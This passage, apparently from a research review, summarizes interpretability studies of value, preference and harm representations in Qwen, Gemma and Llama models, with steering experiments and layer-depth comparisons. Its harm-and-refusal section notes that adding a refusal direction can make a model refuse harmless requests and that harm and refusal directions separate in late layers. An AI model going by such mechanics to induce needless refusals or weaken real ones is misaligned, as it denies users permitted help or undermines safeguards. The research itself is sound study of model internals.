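Tests on other tasks are more convincing. Qwen's activations scored higher on the axis when it was more confident in its answers to competition maths questions. Scores were lower in solutions where the model backtracked with phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually", and they dropped sharply just before it backtracked. Correct programs tended to score higher than versions with errors or lines in the wrong order.

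Steering Qwen towards high value made it more likely to predict success and less likely to backtrack, while steering it towards low value had the opposite effects. When the researchers asked whether the answer was incorrect, high-value steering reduced the number of "yes" replies, so the steering did not simply favour the word "yes". High-value steering also led to shorter programs with fewer comments.

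The axis changes abruptly at layer 13, 36% of the way through the network, where its directions before and after are nearly perpendicular. Jiang and colleagues infer that the representation of value emerges in the middle layers, but the change does not establish when the information first appears. A later layer could represent the same estimate in a new form, or the earlier direction could reflect only a paragraph's progress.

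Training 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word from a list raised how often they chose it from 27% to 88%. In ten of these models, training also raised how often the preferred word had the highest value of all the options, from 24% to 36%, when the word appeared in the model's own reply. This rate barely changed, from 19% to 20%, when the word appeared in the user's list.

Similarly, steering to increase the value of an option in the user's text did not make the original model choose that option more often. The researchers conclude that the axis represents the assistant's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable the option is. In contrast, adding Gemma's preference vector to options in the user's text controlled its choices.

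Jiang and colleagues also built a "boundary" axis by comparing the paragraph in which the player discovers the rule with the first paragraph after the user's approval. After training, the preferred word scored higher on this axis in both the reply and the user's list. Adding the axis to an option in the user's text raised the selection rate from 38% to 44%. They interpret the axis as a more general representation of how good something is, or how likely it is to win approval.

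In the steering comparison, the value axis may have failed partly because the researchers applied it too late to affect how the model read the list. The boundary axis came from layer 19 and the main value axis from layer 21, which is 58% of the way through Qwen3-8B. In Gemma, steering the options at that depth no longer worked, even with the preference vector. Adding both axes at several earlier layers would test this explanation. The unchanged scores in the user's list do not depend on steering, so they still support the distinction between confidence and liking.

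### Recognizing harm and refusing

Language models represent harm and refusal separately. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They computed the difference in mean activations between 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts at two positions. The last token of the request gave them a direction for harm, and the markers between the request and the reply gave them a direction for refusal. Earlier research had shown that adding such a refusal direction to a model's activations can make it refuse harmless requests.

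In Llama, the harm and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and separated most in layers 20 to 28. By layer 27 they were nearly perpendicular. A late layer can therefore represent a request as harmful without representing an upcoming refusal, or the reverse.

The last word of a request and the marker before a reply have different roles, which could explain some of this separation but not all of it. Chua and colleagues also computed the harm and refusal directions from the same part of the replies, averaging over the first 32 tokens, and the two remained nearly perpendicular at layer 27. At that layer, the harm directions from the request and the reply were similar, as were the two refusal directions. The researchers found the same general structure in five families of models.

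The separation is not necessarily a fault. In the Tylenol example, a good assistant should recognize the danger but still reply with urgent medical advice, because refusing to discuss the overdose could do more harm.

Harm recognition may be purely descriptive, while a refusal direction is directed at the output. Neither has to be an evaluation in Gilg and colleagues' sense. A model playing the evil persona could recognize a request as harmful and still prefer it to a harmless one. The late separation in Llama fits a change from assessing a request to preparing a reply, but the assessment does not disappear, since the same late layers contain both the harm and refusal directions.

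### Values from training and values from a prompt

In ordinary speech, values are lasting priorities such as security or tradition. A language model can express them because training made them part of its usual behaviour, or because a prompt tells it to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of expression intrinsic and the second prompted, and ask whether both use the same parts of a network.

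One study used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes achievement, benevolence, power and security. It collected replies to real user questions with and without an instruction to prioritize a value, and another model judged which replies expressed that value. For each value, the difference of means between replies that expressed it and replies that didn't gave a prompted vector when the instruction was present and an intrinsic vector when it was absent.

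In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector for a value learned in training and the vector for the same value requested in a prompt pointed partly in the same direction at layer 14, halfway through the network. Both vectors steered the model most strongly in the middle layers, so depth did not separate the two kinds of value.

Han and colleagues then looked for individual units in the feed-forward blocks that contributed to the vectors. Each unit adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. The researchers compared this vector with an axis common to both kinds of expression and with two opposite directions that distinguish them. They classified a unit as shared, intrinsic or prompted if its vector lay within 30 degrees of the corresponding direction.

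All three kinds appeared, but this classification would produce all three by chance. If units pointed evenly in every direction in the plane, each category would contain a sixth of them. The interventions provide better evidence. Increasing the activity of either shared or unique units could make the model express a value, and the shared units often had the larger effect. The shared axes also partly reproduced Schwartz's arrangement of values, in which similar values lie close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

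The units specific to intrinsic expression generally seemed to respond to situations associated with a value, such as personal projects and overcoming setbacks for achievement. Those specific to prompted expression seemed to respond more to explicit keywords, such as "warning" for security.

To test whether each vector could work without the other, the researchers removed the part the two vectors shared and steered with what remained of each. The next table shows the average increase in expressed values across ten values and five languages.

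| Vector | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, common part removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, common part removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The prompted vector kept most of its effect on the questionnaire after the part common to both vectors was removed. In free answers, what remained of the prompted and intrinsic vectors had almost the same effect. The prompted vector may therefore have done well on the questionnaire partly because it makes the model follow instructions. To test this, the researchers subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each of the ten values and averaged the differences. Steering along this average difference made the model follow instructions better in a translation task unrelated to Schwartz's values.

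These vectors concern the expression of values, which differs from evaluation. A model can write like someone who values tradition without representing tradition as favourable. To show that a vector is evaluative, researchers would need to test whether it predicts the model's choices and whether it changes when the model's preferences change.

### Would a layer label have predicted these depths?

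The next table gives the main depths as fractions of each model's total depth. It leaves out Claude because Anthropic has not published how many layers Claude has.

| Model | Finding | Layers | Fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Steering the tasks changes the choice | 17–26, best at 23 | 27–42%, best at 37% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Patching the closing marker usually changes the choice | 28–34 | 45–55% |
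| Gemma-3-27B | Preference probe generalizes best | 32 | 52% |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | Preference probe is most accurate | 38 | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | Value axis changes direction | after 13 | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | Value axis works well on new rules | 21–22 | 58–61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm and refusal are most similar | about 12 | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm and refusal separate most | 20–28 | 63–88% |

Several changes occur a little over a third of the way through the network. They might reflect a common stage of processing, but the measurements are too different to establish this. Steering success, a change of direction and the similarity of two directions could have different causes, and each figure comes from a single model.

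The best layer for steering Gemma's choices is in the first half of the network, and by the second half the task tokens have lost most of their influence. Dividing the network into a perceptual first half and a cognitive second half would therefore wrongly place Gemma's preferences in the second half. In Claude, the labels "sensory" and "action" would also be misleading if they led someone to look for preferences in the middle-late "action" layers.

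Saying that preferences depend on the middle layers is more accurate but not very useful, because the middle stages in earlier studies covered anything from about half of a network to almost all of it. In Gemma, such a stage would include both layers where steering a task determines the choice and layers where it has no effect.

Whether an intervention changes a model's choice depends as much on the position in the text as on the layer. At layer 23, changing the tasks' tokens could change Gemma's choice, while patching the closing marker had almost no effect. By layer 30, patching the marker usually changed the choice.
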